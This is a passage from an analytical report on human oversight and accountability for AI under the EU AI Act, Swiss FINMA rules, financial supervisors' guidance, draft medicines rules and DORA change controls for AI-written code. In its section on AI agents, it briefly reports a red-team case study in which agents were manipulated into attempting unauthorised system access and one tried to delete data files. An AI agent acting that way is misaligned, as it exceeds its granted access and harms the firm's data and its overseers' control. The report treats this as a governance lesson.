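Logs also may not record why an officer agreed or disagreed with the model. The law firm DLA Piper advises firms to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the model. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require this, but FINMA looks for something very similar, so a bank under both regimes can satisfy them with one procedure.

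### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how certain high-risk systems may affect people's fundamental rights before using them for the first time. This requirement applies to public bodies and private firms that provide public services. It also applies to anyone who deploys a system for assessing individuals' creditworthiness or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Recital 96 mentions banking and insurance entities as examples of such deployers. A private bank that uses AI only for recruitment does not have to carry out this assessment, even though the recruitment system is high-risk.

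The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the bank will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how the bank will implement human oversight
- what it will do if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms

A careful assessment could have prevented the Konstanz refusal. Someone listing the affected groups would probably have included people paid abroad, and would then have had to ask what might go wrong for them. Copying the vendor's generic list of risks would not have revealed the problem.

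The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its assessment, so the authority will receive a description of the oversight arrangements without having to ask. The deployer must also update the assessment when it is out of date. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider has made.

The Omnibus reduced the duplication with data protection law. The European Commission's *Article 27* page has shown the older wording, under which the new assessment "shall complement" the data protection impact assessment required by the GDPR. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, now lets a bank cross-refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. The Commission's AI Office must provide a template questionnaire.

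### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. They can do so only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

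A useful answer to the Konstanz applicant would give the income figure behind the model's recommendation and say that an officer confirmed the refusal without seeing the payslip. The bank might be reluctant to include the second point, but that is the part that describes the system's role.

The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an opinion arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. This is convincing for fully automated decisions. For consumer loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive also provides a right to an explanation when the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

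But the GDPR right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, and many firms keep a person in the process. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading an AI ranking, the applicant may have no clear right to an explanation except under Article 86. The same could be true if an underwriter declines someone's life insurance application based on a model's output.

The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations to let consumers effectively challenge AI decisions. This is a good practical standard, and a letter saying that "several factors, including income" influenced the result would not meet it.

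The right's starting date is less clear. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date as 2 August 2026, but the page predates the Omnibus. On a literal reading, the postponement does not cover Article 86, so applicants could already demand explanations.

December 2027 is still the better answer for when Article 86 starts to apply. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk has been postponed. Article 111's exemption for older systems also supports this date, because it depends on the same deadline. But on this reading, if a bank never significantly changes an old model, its applicants may never gain the right under Article 86.

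### What financial institutions can meet through existing rules

EU financial law already requires banks and insurers to have governance arrangements, so the AI Act lets them use some of these to meet its own requirements. This covers much of the paperwork, but not the requirements for the people who oversee the systems.

| Duty | Can existing financial governance rules satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Provider's quality management, including the accountability framework (Article 17) | Yes, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting |
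| Deployer's routine monitoring (Article 26) | Yes |
| Deployer's logs (Article 26) | The bank must keep them, as part of its existing documentation |
| Assigning competent overseers (Article 26) | No |
| Telling people about the system (Article 26) | No |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | No, but the bank may reuse its data protection assessment |
| Explanation (Article 86) | No |

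The concession on Article 17 could weaken the accountability framework. A German bank that builds its own credit model can satisfy that part of the Act by following EU rules on internal governance, and the duty maps under those rules do not have to mention AI. The bank could therefore meet the legal requirement without any document stating who answers for the model. Article 17 also requires financial institutions to take the relevant technical standards into account, which may limit this problem in practice.

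The wording also seems to put Swiss banks at a disadvantage. The concessions apply only to institutions with governance duties under "Union financial services law". A subsidiary in Frankfurt has such duties, but the Zurich bank answers to FINMA under Swiss law. If the Act covers the Konstanz loan, the Zurich bank would apparently have to meet the monitoring duty in full, even if its Swiss controls were just as strict. The drafters may not have thought of this case. Until an authority says otherwise, the bank should document its monitoring of the model separately.

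### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook* gives the same figures. The higher amount applies to most firms, but the lower applies to small and medium-sized enterprises and, under the Omnibus, also to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps.

Article 99 applies the same ceiling to providers' duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 17, and to the transparency duties in Article 50. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can cost up to EUR 7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, carry the highest fines, up to EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover.

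Article 99 sets no maximum fine for breaches of Article 4 on AI literacy, Article 27 on impact assessments or Article 86 on explanations. Member states must still lay down penalties for them, as for any infringement of the Act, but the amounts may differ between countries. A firm that skips its impact assessment cannot assume that the EUR 15 million ceiling applies.

The AI Act's fines apply to the provider or deployer. An employee whom a bank assigns to oversee a model is neither, so the Act does not expose her to a fine for approving files without checking them. If she oversees the model badly because the bank gave her no training or time, the bank is in breach. The FADP, by contrast, usually punishes individuals. National financial supervisors, not the AI Office, will normally enforce the high-risk duties against EU banks.

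### The missing standard on human oversight

Article 14 sets goals but does not specify how much an overseer must understand or how quickly a system must stop. The Act leaves such details largely to European technical standards, which are voluntary. However, once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

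The relevant draft standard is prEN 18229-1, the first part of a "trust framework" for AI. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists it under the short title "Logging", but its full title also includes transparency and human oversight. In July 2026 it was in public consultation, which ran until 20 August. The drafters must address the comments before the standard can be approved and published, and the Commission still has to reference it.

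The quality management standard, which is relevant to Article 17, was further along. Member states had approved it, and Danish Standards expected it to be published during the summer.

Article 14 will apply to credit models from December 2027, even if the oversight standard is not ready by then. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to begin only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, subject to a final deadline. The Parliament and Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

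Deployers will get less help from it in any case, because the presumption covers how providers build their systems, not how a bank selects and trains its overseers. Banks will have to look for that help in the guidelines that the Commission must write on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. The Omnibus added Article 26 to that list.

### Duties outside the high-risk list

Most AI in a bank is not high-risk. Article 26 does not require an overseer for a tool that summarises meetings or drafts market commentary, but two other duties, both already in force, may apply to it.

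#### AI literacy

Under the final wording of Article 4, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". The duty also covers contractors and others who operate or use AI systems on the firm's behalf. Firms must consider what these people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. Under a new sentence in the article, firms need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

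The Commission's proposal would have removed firms' AI literacy duty and left it to the Commission and member states to encourage literacy. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament insisted on keeping the duty in a softer form.

A bank can therefore comply even if some employees learn little from a course, as long as it took suitable measures. But Article 26 requires the people it appoints to oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. A credit officer who has never learned what errors the credit model makes would not meet that requirement just by attending a general course on AI.

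#### Text that a person has reviewed

Article 50 requires deployers to disclose that AI has generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule could well cover a bank's public commentary on interest rates or the housing market, but it does not cover a loan refusal, which is a private letter.

The bank does not need to label the text if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Since a company is a legal person, the bank itself can hold that responsibility. It does not have to name an editor, though doing so would make this exemption easier to prove.

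The Act does not define how thorough the review must be. An economist who checks the figures and rewrites a misleading paragraph has clearly reviewed the text, but someone who only corrects two commas before publishing probably has not, if the exemption is to have any purpose. A bank that drops the label takes public responsibility for the content, including any invented statistic that the economist missed.

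The exemption for reviewed text does not extend to deepfakes. If the bank publishes a realistic AI-generated video of its chief economist, it must disclose that the video is artificial, even if people have reviewed and approved it. The AI system's provider has a separate duty to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, which also applies regardless of human review. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the grace period for that marking ended on 2 December.

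## What do sector supervisors add, in finance and beyond?

Most AI in finance is not high-risk under the AI Act. An insurer whose model sets car premiums, or an investment firm whose advisers consult a chatbot, does not have to appoint overseers under Article 26. Financial supervisors apply older laws on insurance, banking and investment services to such uses, and these laws bind firms whatever tools they use. Medicines regulators have been stricter, drafting rules that would bar whole types of model from critical work.

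### Insurance

Suppose the Konstanz loan applicant later asks a German insurer for a car insurance quote, and a model sets the premium. Motor insurance is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but it falls within the *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors.

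The Opinion interprets existing rules and creates no new ones, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). Those rules are Solvency II (which governs insurers' finances and organisation), the Insurance Distribution Directive, DORA and the GDPR. EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors, so the German insurer cannot breach it, but the insurer's supervisor will probably consider it when judging whether the insurer has breached Solvency II. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* notes that the Opinion also concerns intermediaries, such as brokers.

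EIOPA's Opinion excludes AI systems that the AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk, according to *Consultation on EIOPA's Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), a summary by the Actuarial Association of Europe. A health insurer's pricing model could therefore fall under the Act while its claims model falls under the Opinion.

The draft Opinion expected insurers to define the roles and responsibilities of relevant staff clearly, as the newsletter item *EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* reported. Solvency II already settles the main ones. It makes the insurer's management body ultimately responsible for complying with insurance law, and it requires four control functions. For the car premium, they might divide the work like this:

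- Risk management includes the model in its assessment of the insurer's risks.
- Compliance checks the pricing against the law, for example the EU rule against charging men and women different premiums.
- The actuarial function gives an opinion on underwriting policy, so it is well placed to notice premiums drifting away from the cost of claims.
- Internal audit checks whether the others did their work.

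The pricing department, rather than any of these functions, runs the model. Solvency II does not specify who in that department runs it, so the insurer has to decide.

The Opinion also covers human oversight. A person can hardly approve every car premium, because online customers expect a quote within seconds. The insurer could instead limit how far the model may move a premium, have an underwriter look at quotes outside the limits, and let a particular manager restore the previous tariff.

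EIOPA takes a risk-based and proportionate approach, so how much of this an insurer needs depends on the use. The insurer assesses what harm a system could do and sets its controls to match, so a tool that sorts the post needs very few. Two insurers might reasonably treat the same pricing model differently if one uses it to support underwriters and the other uses it to issue quotes without them.

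EIOPA supplies a documentation template in Annex I. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, calls it the closest thing any regulator has published to a worked example for non-life pricing models. It also argues that British insurers should not ignore the Opinion, because many belong to EU groups that will build one framework to the highest common standard. It counts Zurich's British business among them, although Zurich is a Swiss group. The same argument applies to Swiss groups that own insurers in the EU. An insurer that operates only in Switzerland can use the template, but answers to FINMA under Swiss law.

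### Banking

In January 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA) set up a team to compare the AI Act's high-risk requirements with EU banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness and credit scoring, a high-risk use, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). The EBA published the main results in a factsheet on 21 November 2025. The legal news site Regulation Tomorrow reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions and no immediate need to write new guidelines or review existing ones.

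The annex to a letter to the European Commission matches banking duties with the AI Act's requirements, including requirements from which the Act gives banks no relief (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). They match most closely in risk management and governance, where the Act's concepts align with DORA and with banks' internal governance rules, according to the National Law Review. The EBA's guidelines on granting loans already cover automated credit models.

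A match in the annex is useful evidence, but it does not exempt a bank from any requirement. Unless the Act gives relief, the bank must meet the Act's requirement and can at most reuse its existing controls and documents to do so. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that the two frameworks may not integrate seamlessly even though they have no significant contradictions.

Under the EBA's conclusion, banking law applies to AI that is not high-risk without an AI supplement. The Act's credit entry excludes fraud detectors, for example, but a bank must still govern them, manage their technical risks and control any supplier, much as it would for other important software.

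The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found only a few firms that applied data management standards effectively and adapted them to AI models, according to the law firm Linklaters.

The EBA's plans for 2026 and 2027 focus on supervision rather than new rules for banks, and include a common supervisory approach and closer cooperation between financial supervisors and the market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA's factsheet and a European Parliament resolution of 25 November 2025 both emphasise proportionate implementation without unnecessary burdens. The delay of the high-risk duties to December 2027 gives the EBA more time to agree on an approach before banks have to comply.

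### Investment services

Investment advice is not on the high-risk list either. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) addressed it in *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a public statement issued on 30 May about services to retail investors. Firms that use AI must still comply with MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and act in the client's best interest.

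National Technology News' *ESMA issues first AI guardrails for banks amid booming adoption* quotes ESMA's statement that management bodies remain responsible for a firm's decisions, "irrespective of whether those decisions are taken by people or AI-based tools". The statement is guidance, but for investment advice it rests on a binding rule in Article 54 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565, which supplements MiFID II. The article provides that using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for checking that its advice suits the client.

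ESMA's statement extends to AI tools that staff use without approval. If an adviser in Frankfurt asks a public chatbot which fund would suit a retired client, and passes on its suggestion of a volatile technology fund, the firm is responsible for the unsuitable advice even if nobody in management knew about the chatbot. The management body therefore needs a policy on such tools and some way of finding out whether staff follow it.

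ESMA also warned that both firms and clients may rely too heavily on AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2024). Over-reliance by clients is harder for a firm to control than its own. An adviser can question a chatbot's suggestion, but the client may trust it more because a computer produced it.

ESMA also expects firms to document how they use AI in investment services, including the decision-making processes, data sources and algorithms and any later changes to them, and to record related client complaints. More generally, MiFID II requires firms to keep enough records for a supervisor to check their compliance, and to explain to retail clients why advice suits them. In the Frankfurt case, it would be sensible to keep a record of what the adviser told the chatbot about the client, what the chatbot suggested and why the adviser agreed.

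IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, issued an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026, according to a consultation response from GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms.

### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind firms. On 15 October 2026, it published the final version of twelve practices for adopting AI responsibly. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them. Four cover governance across the firm, and eight cover how firms manage individual AI uses from design to retirement. All twelve apply to banks, insurers and other financial institutions, whether or not a use is high-risk under the AI Act.

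The FSB's consultation version, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dates from 10 June and calls the practices a "menu". According to DIGIT, the FSB added considerations on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers after the consultation.

#### What senior people should do

In the June text, the board and senior management take responsibility for the direction of AI adoption and for clear roles throughout the firm. The board also promotes clear accountability among senior managers for carrying out its approach. The FSB gives them some fairly concrete tasks:

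- Set limits on AI when deciding how much risk the firm will take. The board might, for example, prohibit fully automated decisions in critical business areas.
- Obtain regular information on whether the firm's approach still works, including whether earlier decisions not to use AI still make sense.
- Pay for the necessary skills and technology. The skills must extend to the board itself.

Below the board, the people who test and audit AI should be independent of those who develop it. After launch, staff who did not help design the system should monitor it. The firm should also document who is responsible at each stage, for example in a responsibility matrix. This comes closer to naming individuals than FINMA's guidance does, although the FSB doesn't call for a single owner for each system.

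The FSB calls human oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, but does not mention incentives. The FSB suggests measuring staff on the quality of their oversight decisions. For the credit officer in Zurich, that would mean checking a sample of her files for missed errors, not just counting how many she closed. The FSB also lists, among common misconceptions about AI, the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight.

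#### What changes with AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them. The FSB considers it impractical for people to watch agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. DIGIT reports a case study in which testers at a large life insurer could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without authorisation, and one agent tried to delete data files.

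The FSB's answer is to limit what an agent can do before it starts. Suppose the Zurich bank wants an agent to refund customers whom it has overcharged. Under the June text, the bank would:

- give the agent its own identifier and only the access it needs, so that it can read fee records but not payslips
- keep it away from the payment system, or at least require a person to approve refunds above a set amount
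- record its reasoning at each decision point, the tools it used and the result
- investigate if the person approving refunds never changes anything

Some banks already approve an agent for use within defined limits and record that "certification" in their AI inventory. This makes sense when several departments use the same agent, because each might otherwise assume that another had checked it.

Software may have to do much of the monitoring, but the FSB maintains that institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". It also suggests adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison is useful for access rights, which a bank should withdraw from a retired agent as it would from a former employee. But a bank cannot discipline an agent or cut its bonus, so the comparison is less useful for accountability, and each agent's entry in the inventory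 needs to name an accountable person.

#### Will voluntary practices stay voluntary?

GFMA asked the FSB not to let the practices become prescriptive rules. Its concern is understandable, because a supervisor may well use an international list to judge whether a bank's controls are adequate. The FSB strongly encourages boards to refer to the practices, but it also wants firms to adapt them to their size and to the importance of each use. A small bank that uses AI to summarise meetings could reasonably ignore most of them.

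FINMA's guidance does not mention agents, and a Swiss firm has to show that its own arrangements are adequate. Following the FSB's practices on agents would give the firm a reasoned basis for its choices, but would not prove that its arrangements are adequate.

### Medicines manufacturing

Outside finance, the clearest example is Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. The EU and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, jointly published the draft on 7 July 2025 for their respective guides, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025).

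#### Which models the draft bars

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example is a camera system that rejects cracked vials. Such a model should be static (it does not learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). A model that reports 93% confidence in a crack can still be deterministic if it reports 93% every time for the same image.

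The draft says that manufacturers should not use the following in critical applications:

- models that keep learning during use
- models that may give different outputs for identical inputs
- generative AI, including large language models

Generative AI may still help with non-critical work, such as drafting a training handout, but qualified and trained staff must always be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

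#### When a person must be in the loop

The draft does not require a person to approve every output of a critical model. If the camera system passes its tests, it can reject vials by itself. Human review becomes important when the model only advises an operator and the manufacturer has therefore tested it less thoroughly. The manufacturer must then describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and performance "like any other manual process", and keep records. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, the operator may have to check every output.

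This view of human review is more demanding than the one in the financial texts. A manufacturer can't use a reviewer to justify weak testing unless it also checks that the reviewer performs consistently. Under the same approach, the Zurich bank could not rely on the credit officer's approval to make up for an untested model. It would have to find out how often officers catch a wrong income figure.

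The draft also requires an expert in the manufacturing process to take responsibility, before testing, for describing what the model is for, including rare inputs and known limitations. Such an expert must also take responsibility, before testing, for setting the minimum acceptable results, which must be at least as good as the performance of the process the model replaces. A manufacturer that wants to replace its human inspectors therefore has to know how many cracked vials they miss.

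#### Is the ban likely to survive?

As of 6 December 2026, Annex 22 is still a draft. The consultation ended in October 2025. According to GMP Publishing, many respondents opposed a categorical ban on technologies such as language models and preferred rules based on how critical a use is. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is now reassessing the ban and held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert views on safeguards, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* had announced. Publication is planned for early 2027, according to the minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026).

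The case for the ban is that language models fit poorly with the way manufacturers prove that equipment works. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that manufacturers don't know what data a language model learned from, so they cannot show that their test cases were new to it. The model's explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true. Even so, Drapeau doubts that the ban will last.

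The respondents have a point about criticality, because a ban on a technology doesn't account for how much a particular use could harm patients. But the draft already limits the ban to critical applications, and Drapeau's objections about testing apply most strongly to those. If EMA replaces the ban with human review, it should at least keep the requirement to monitor the reviewers.

#### How it reaches Swiss manufacturers

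Annex 22 would probably affect Swiss manufacturers even though it would not bind them as EU law. Switzerland's medicines authority, Swissmedic, belongs to PIC/S, and Swiss licensing rules refer manufacturers to international GMP standards, so Swiss inspectors are likely to use the annex if PIC/S adopts it. Switzerland and the EU also recognise each other's GMP inspections under an agreement that depends on equivalent standards, so a large difference over AI would be awkward for both sides. A factory in Basel that exports to Germany should therefore plan for the annex, although its final content and Swiss starting date are undecided.

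### Legal force, names and records compared

| Text | Legal force | Who must be named | What must be recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIOPA Opinion | Not binding; interprets binding insurance law for supervisors | No single AI owner; staff need defined roles, and Solvency II requires people to head the four control functions | Documentation for AI systems, with a template in Annex I |
| EBA mapping | None of its own; compares existing laws | Nobody new; banking law's statements of duties still apply | Nothing new |
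| ESMA statement | Not binding; explains MiFID II, which is | Nobody by name; the management body is responsible | Use of AI, including decision-making processes, data sources, algorithms and changes; related client complaints; under MiFID II, also why advice suits the client |
| FSB practices | Voluntary | Staff responsible at each stage of an AI system's life | AI uses, their risks, data, tests and accountability; for agents, also key steps and tools used |
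| PIC/S and EU draft Annex 22 | None yet; would become guidance on binding manufacturing rules | A process expert for the intended use and acceptance criteria | Intended use, test plan, test data and results, changes, and human review where it makes up for reduced testing |

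## Who answers for code that an AI has written?

A bank has to answer for code that an AI has written, because financial regulation controls how banks change their software. Those controls cover every change, whether a developer typed it, copied it from a website or had an AI agent produce it. FINMA's Guidance 08/2024, the FADP and the EU AI Act contain no rule specifically about AI-written code.

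The three instruments still apply in limited ways. A coding assistant is an AI application, so under FINMA's guidance it belongs in the bank's inventory. The FADP applies if a developer pastes customer records into the assistant to reproduce an error. But to determine who must check code and who may release it, a bank has to look at the older rules.

### The Swiss rules on software changes

In Switzerland those rules are in FINMA's *Operational risks and resilience* (2022), better known as Circular 2023/1, which has applied to banks and securities firms since January 2024. Its section on change management is only three paragraphs long:

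- The bank must define procedures, processes and controls for every phase of developing or buying ICT, and consider in each phase how the change affects its ICT risks.
- It must keep development and test environments separate from production, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. It must also settle who has which tasks and access rights.
- It must define and approve the requirements for new technology, then test and validate them according to how critical they are.

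The executive board has to ensure that these controls are documented and applied, and that enough qualified staff carry them out. The board of directors approves the principles for managing operational risk and the strategy for ICT risk, monitors whether the bank applies them, and decides at least once a year how much operational risk the bank will tolerate. Directors do not have to approve individual pieces of code, but if they let agents write most of the bank's software, they should know that they are accepting a risk.

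Smaller banks (FINMA categories 4 and 5) are exempt from the paragraph on separate environments and from a requirement to take account of how new technology affects ICT risks. Both exemptions predate coding agents. A small bank would be unwise to use the first, because an agent that can reach the live payment system from a developer's laptop is as dangerous at a small bank as at a large one.

Circular 2023/1 on operational risk is still a circular, not an ordinance. FINMA had to check whether its circulars contained rules that belong in binding law. *Regulation*, a chapter of FINMA's reporting on 2025, states that this review is complete. The last conversions, which should take effect on 1 January 2027, concern risk diversification, positions within a group and liquidity, not operational risk. PwC's *Aufsichtsrechtliche Projekte* (2026), an overview of Swiss financial regulation from July,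 still lists the circular and notes that its last transition periods ended on 1 January 2026.

### The EU rules on software changes

A subsidiary in Frankfurt faces much more detailed rules. They are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), a technical standard that supplements DORA and is directly binding. Articles 16 and 17 contain most of what matters for code:

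- **Requirements.** The business department concerned and the owner of the system approve what the software has to do, in particular for security.
- **Testing.** The bank tests and approves every system before use and again after maintenance. How much it tests depends on how critical the system is.
- **Source code review.** The review must include static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. The bank must analyse any weaknesses, adopt a plan to deal with them and monitor that plan.
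- **Independent approval.** Those who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and those who implement it.
- **Documentation.** The bank records the purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome of each change.
- **Fall-back.** Somebody has the job of aborting a change that goes wrong, or of recovering from it.

Article 17 applies to "all changes to software", and according to the recitals, changes of any size carry risk. Neither of these two articles distinguishes between human and machine authors, so an agent's two-line correction needs the same kind of approval as a developer's.

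Article 16 also covers systems that people outside the ICT department build or manage, although the bank may adjust the controls to the risk. The drafters probably had spreadsheets in mind. The provision matters more now that an accountant can describe a reconciliation tool to an AI agent and have it running within hours, without knowing that the bank has a testing procedure.

### Could an AI reviewer satisfy these rules?

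An AI can do a good deal of the checking under DORA's standard, but it cannot take over the decisions:

| Step | Could an AI do it? |
|---|---|
| Approve the requirements | No. This belongs to the business department and the system's owner |
| Test whether the software performs as intended | Yes, once people have settled what it should do |
| Review the source code | Largely. Static and dynamic testing are already jobs for software |
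| Deal with the weaknesses found | It can propose a plan, but the bank must adopt one |
| Approve the change | Probably only within limits that the approving department has set |

The last row is debatable. Article 17 requires independence between "functions", and a function in a bank is a part of the organisation with staff and a head. A developer who has one agent write the code and another approve it has not involved a second function, even if the agents run on different companies' models. Using two models may still be worthwhile, since a model that misunderstood the task when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when reviewing it.

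However, the article calls for "mechanisms to ensure" independence, not a signature on every change. The approving department could decide in advance that certain harmless changes, such as new wording on a help page, go live automatically once they pass a fixed set of tests. Its head would then answer for setting those conditions. This seems a fair reading, but a supervisor could reject it for any code that moves money.

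The Swiss circular doesn't mention source code review or require a separate approver for each change, so the Zurich bank could give an AI reviewer a larger role than its Frankfurt subsidiary could. The bank would still need qualified people to run the process, and it must regularly assess whether it separates tasks well enough to prevent conflicts of interest.

### When the AI Act applies to the software

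The AI Act regulates AI systems, and software doesn't become one just because an AI wrote it. A routine that resends a failed payment after thirty seconds follows fixed instructions, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The Act's definition of an AI system depends on whether the finished system itself infers how to produce its outputs. The payment routine does not, so it should fall outside the definition even though an agent wrote its code. For the same reason, an objection based on Recital 12 should fail. The recital excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and a lawyer could point out that no natural person defined the rules in an agent's code.

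Different rules apply when the product is a high-risk system. If the agent writes part of the credit model instead of the payment software, the model's provider must bring that code under its quality management from December 2027. The requirements are the same as for code written by hand.

A firm that uses AI-written code could also lose its exemption for older systems, because the exemption lasts only until a system's design changes significantly. If an agent can rewrite an old scoring model in a weekend, a bank will be more tempted to do it, and so more likely to trigger the full high-risk duties without noticing.

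### One change, from draft to production

The Zurich bank's payment software sends orders to a clearing system, which settles payments between banks. Sometimes the connection drops before a confirmation arrives, and a clerk has to find out what happened and resend the order. The payments department wants to automate this, so a developer gives the task to an AI agent, which writes 140 lines of code and a set of tests, all of which pass.

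The draft gives each repeated order a new reference number, which is a serious flaw. If the clearing system received the original order and only the confirmation got lost, it will treat the repeat as a separate payment, and a customer will pay her rent twice. The agent's tests don't reveal this because they simulate only orders that never arrived.

Here is how the bank could divide the decisions. The job titles are illustrative, since neither the circular nor DORA's standard prescribes them:

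| Step | Who decides | What they must have understood | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Head of payments | A repeated order must never move money twice | Approved requirement |
| AI draft | Developer who submits it | What the code does when only the confirmation is lost | Commit naming both developer and agent; log of the agent's actions |
| Tests | Tester | Which failures the tests simulate, and which they leave out | Test cases and results for that version |
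| Code review | Second developer | The new code, and how the clearing system recognises a repeat | Reviewer's name, comments and verdict |
| Approval | Change manager outside the development team | The remaining risk and the fall-back plan, but not every line | Approval with purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome |
| Release | Head of payment operations | Which signs indicate a fault, and how to switch the function off | Release log, monitoring figures, any reversal |

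Who answers for the double rent payment depends on the step at which understanding was missing. If the head of payments wrote only "resend after thirty seconds", she failed in her task of writing a complete requirement. If she also wrote "never pay twice", the developer should have asked how the draft ensured this. The tester should have noticed that no test covered a lost confirmation, and the reviewer was best placed to notice the new reference number. The change manager did not need to read the code, but would find it hard to defend approving a payment change without asking which failures the bank had tested.

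A developer who submits code is responsible for that decision, even if an AI agent wrote the code. This responsibility comes from how the bank has assigned its tasks, not from any statute that makes developers personally answerable. The bank answers to the customer and FINMA for all of this work. Contract and product liability law determine whether it can recover its loss from the agent's supplier.

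#### Whose name is on the commit?

A commit is a saved change in the code's version history, and it carries an author's name. Developers can usually commit an agent's work under their own name, and then nobody can later tell which parts the agent wrote. If the commit names only the agent, investigators have no named person to question.

The recitals to DORA's standard call on firms to uniquely identify each person and system that accesses their information, and to ensure accountability even where people share an account. The simplest way to do both is to give the agent its own account and link each of its commits to the person who gave it the task. Article 12 of the standard also requires firms to log change management events and protect those logs from tampering and deletion, so an agent should not be able to edit the record of what it did.

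### How carefully do people check AI-written code?

The table assumes that the developer and the reviewer actually read the code. Research from 2026 gives some reason to doubt it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's main code, and is where review normally takes place. Most of the AI-generated requests received no review. When there was a review, other AI agents did most of it, and people often took part by steering an agent rather than assessing the code themselves. Human-written requests were more likely to be reviewed only by humans.

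GitHub contains many hobby projects, so a bank's figures should look better. The finding on what counts as review is more worrying. Duma and colleagues warn against treating review activity as a measure of human oversight. A compliance officer who sees eleven comments under a change may conclude that people examined it closely, even if a developer wrote only one of them ("please fix") and two agents exchanged the rest.

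Where people do review AI-written code, it seems to take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could be due to worse code, more careful reviewers or agents that need repeated instructions, and the figure alone doesn't distinguish between these. The paper also cites Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, structure, style, testing and security, as well as whether the code worked.

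Knowing that an AI wrote the code may slow reviewers down. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) found that developers took longer over code labelled as the work of a language model but did not examine it more thoroughly. A bank should therefore not expect a label to make reviewers more careful, particularly as people in a laboratory know that someone is tracking their eyes.

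#### Code and actions are different things to check

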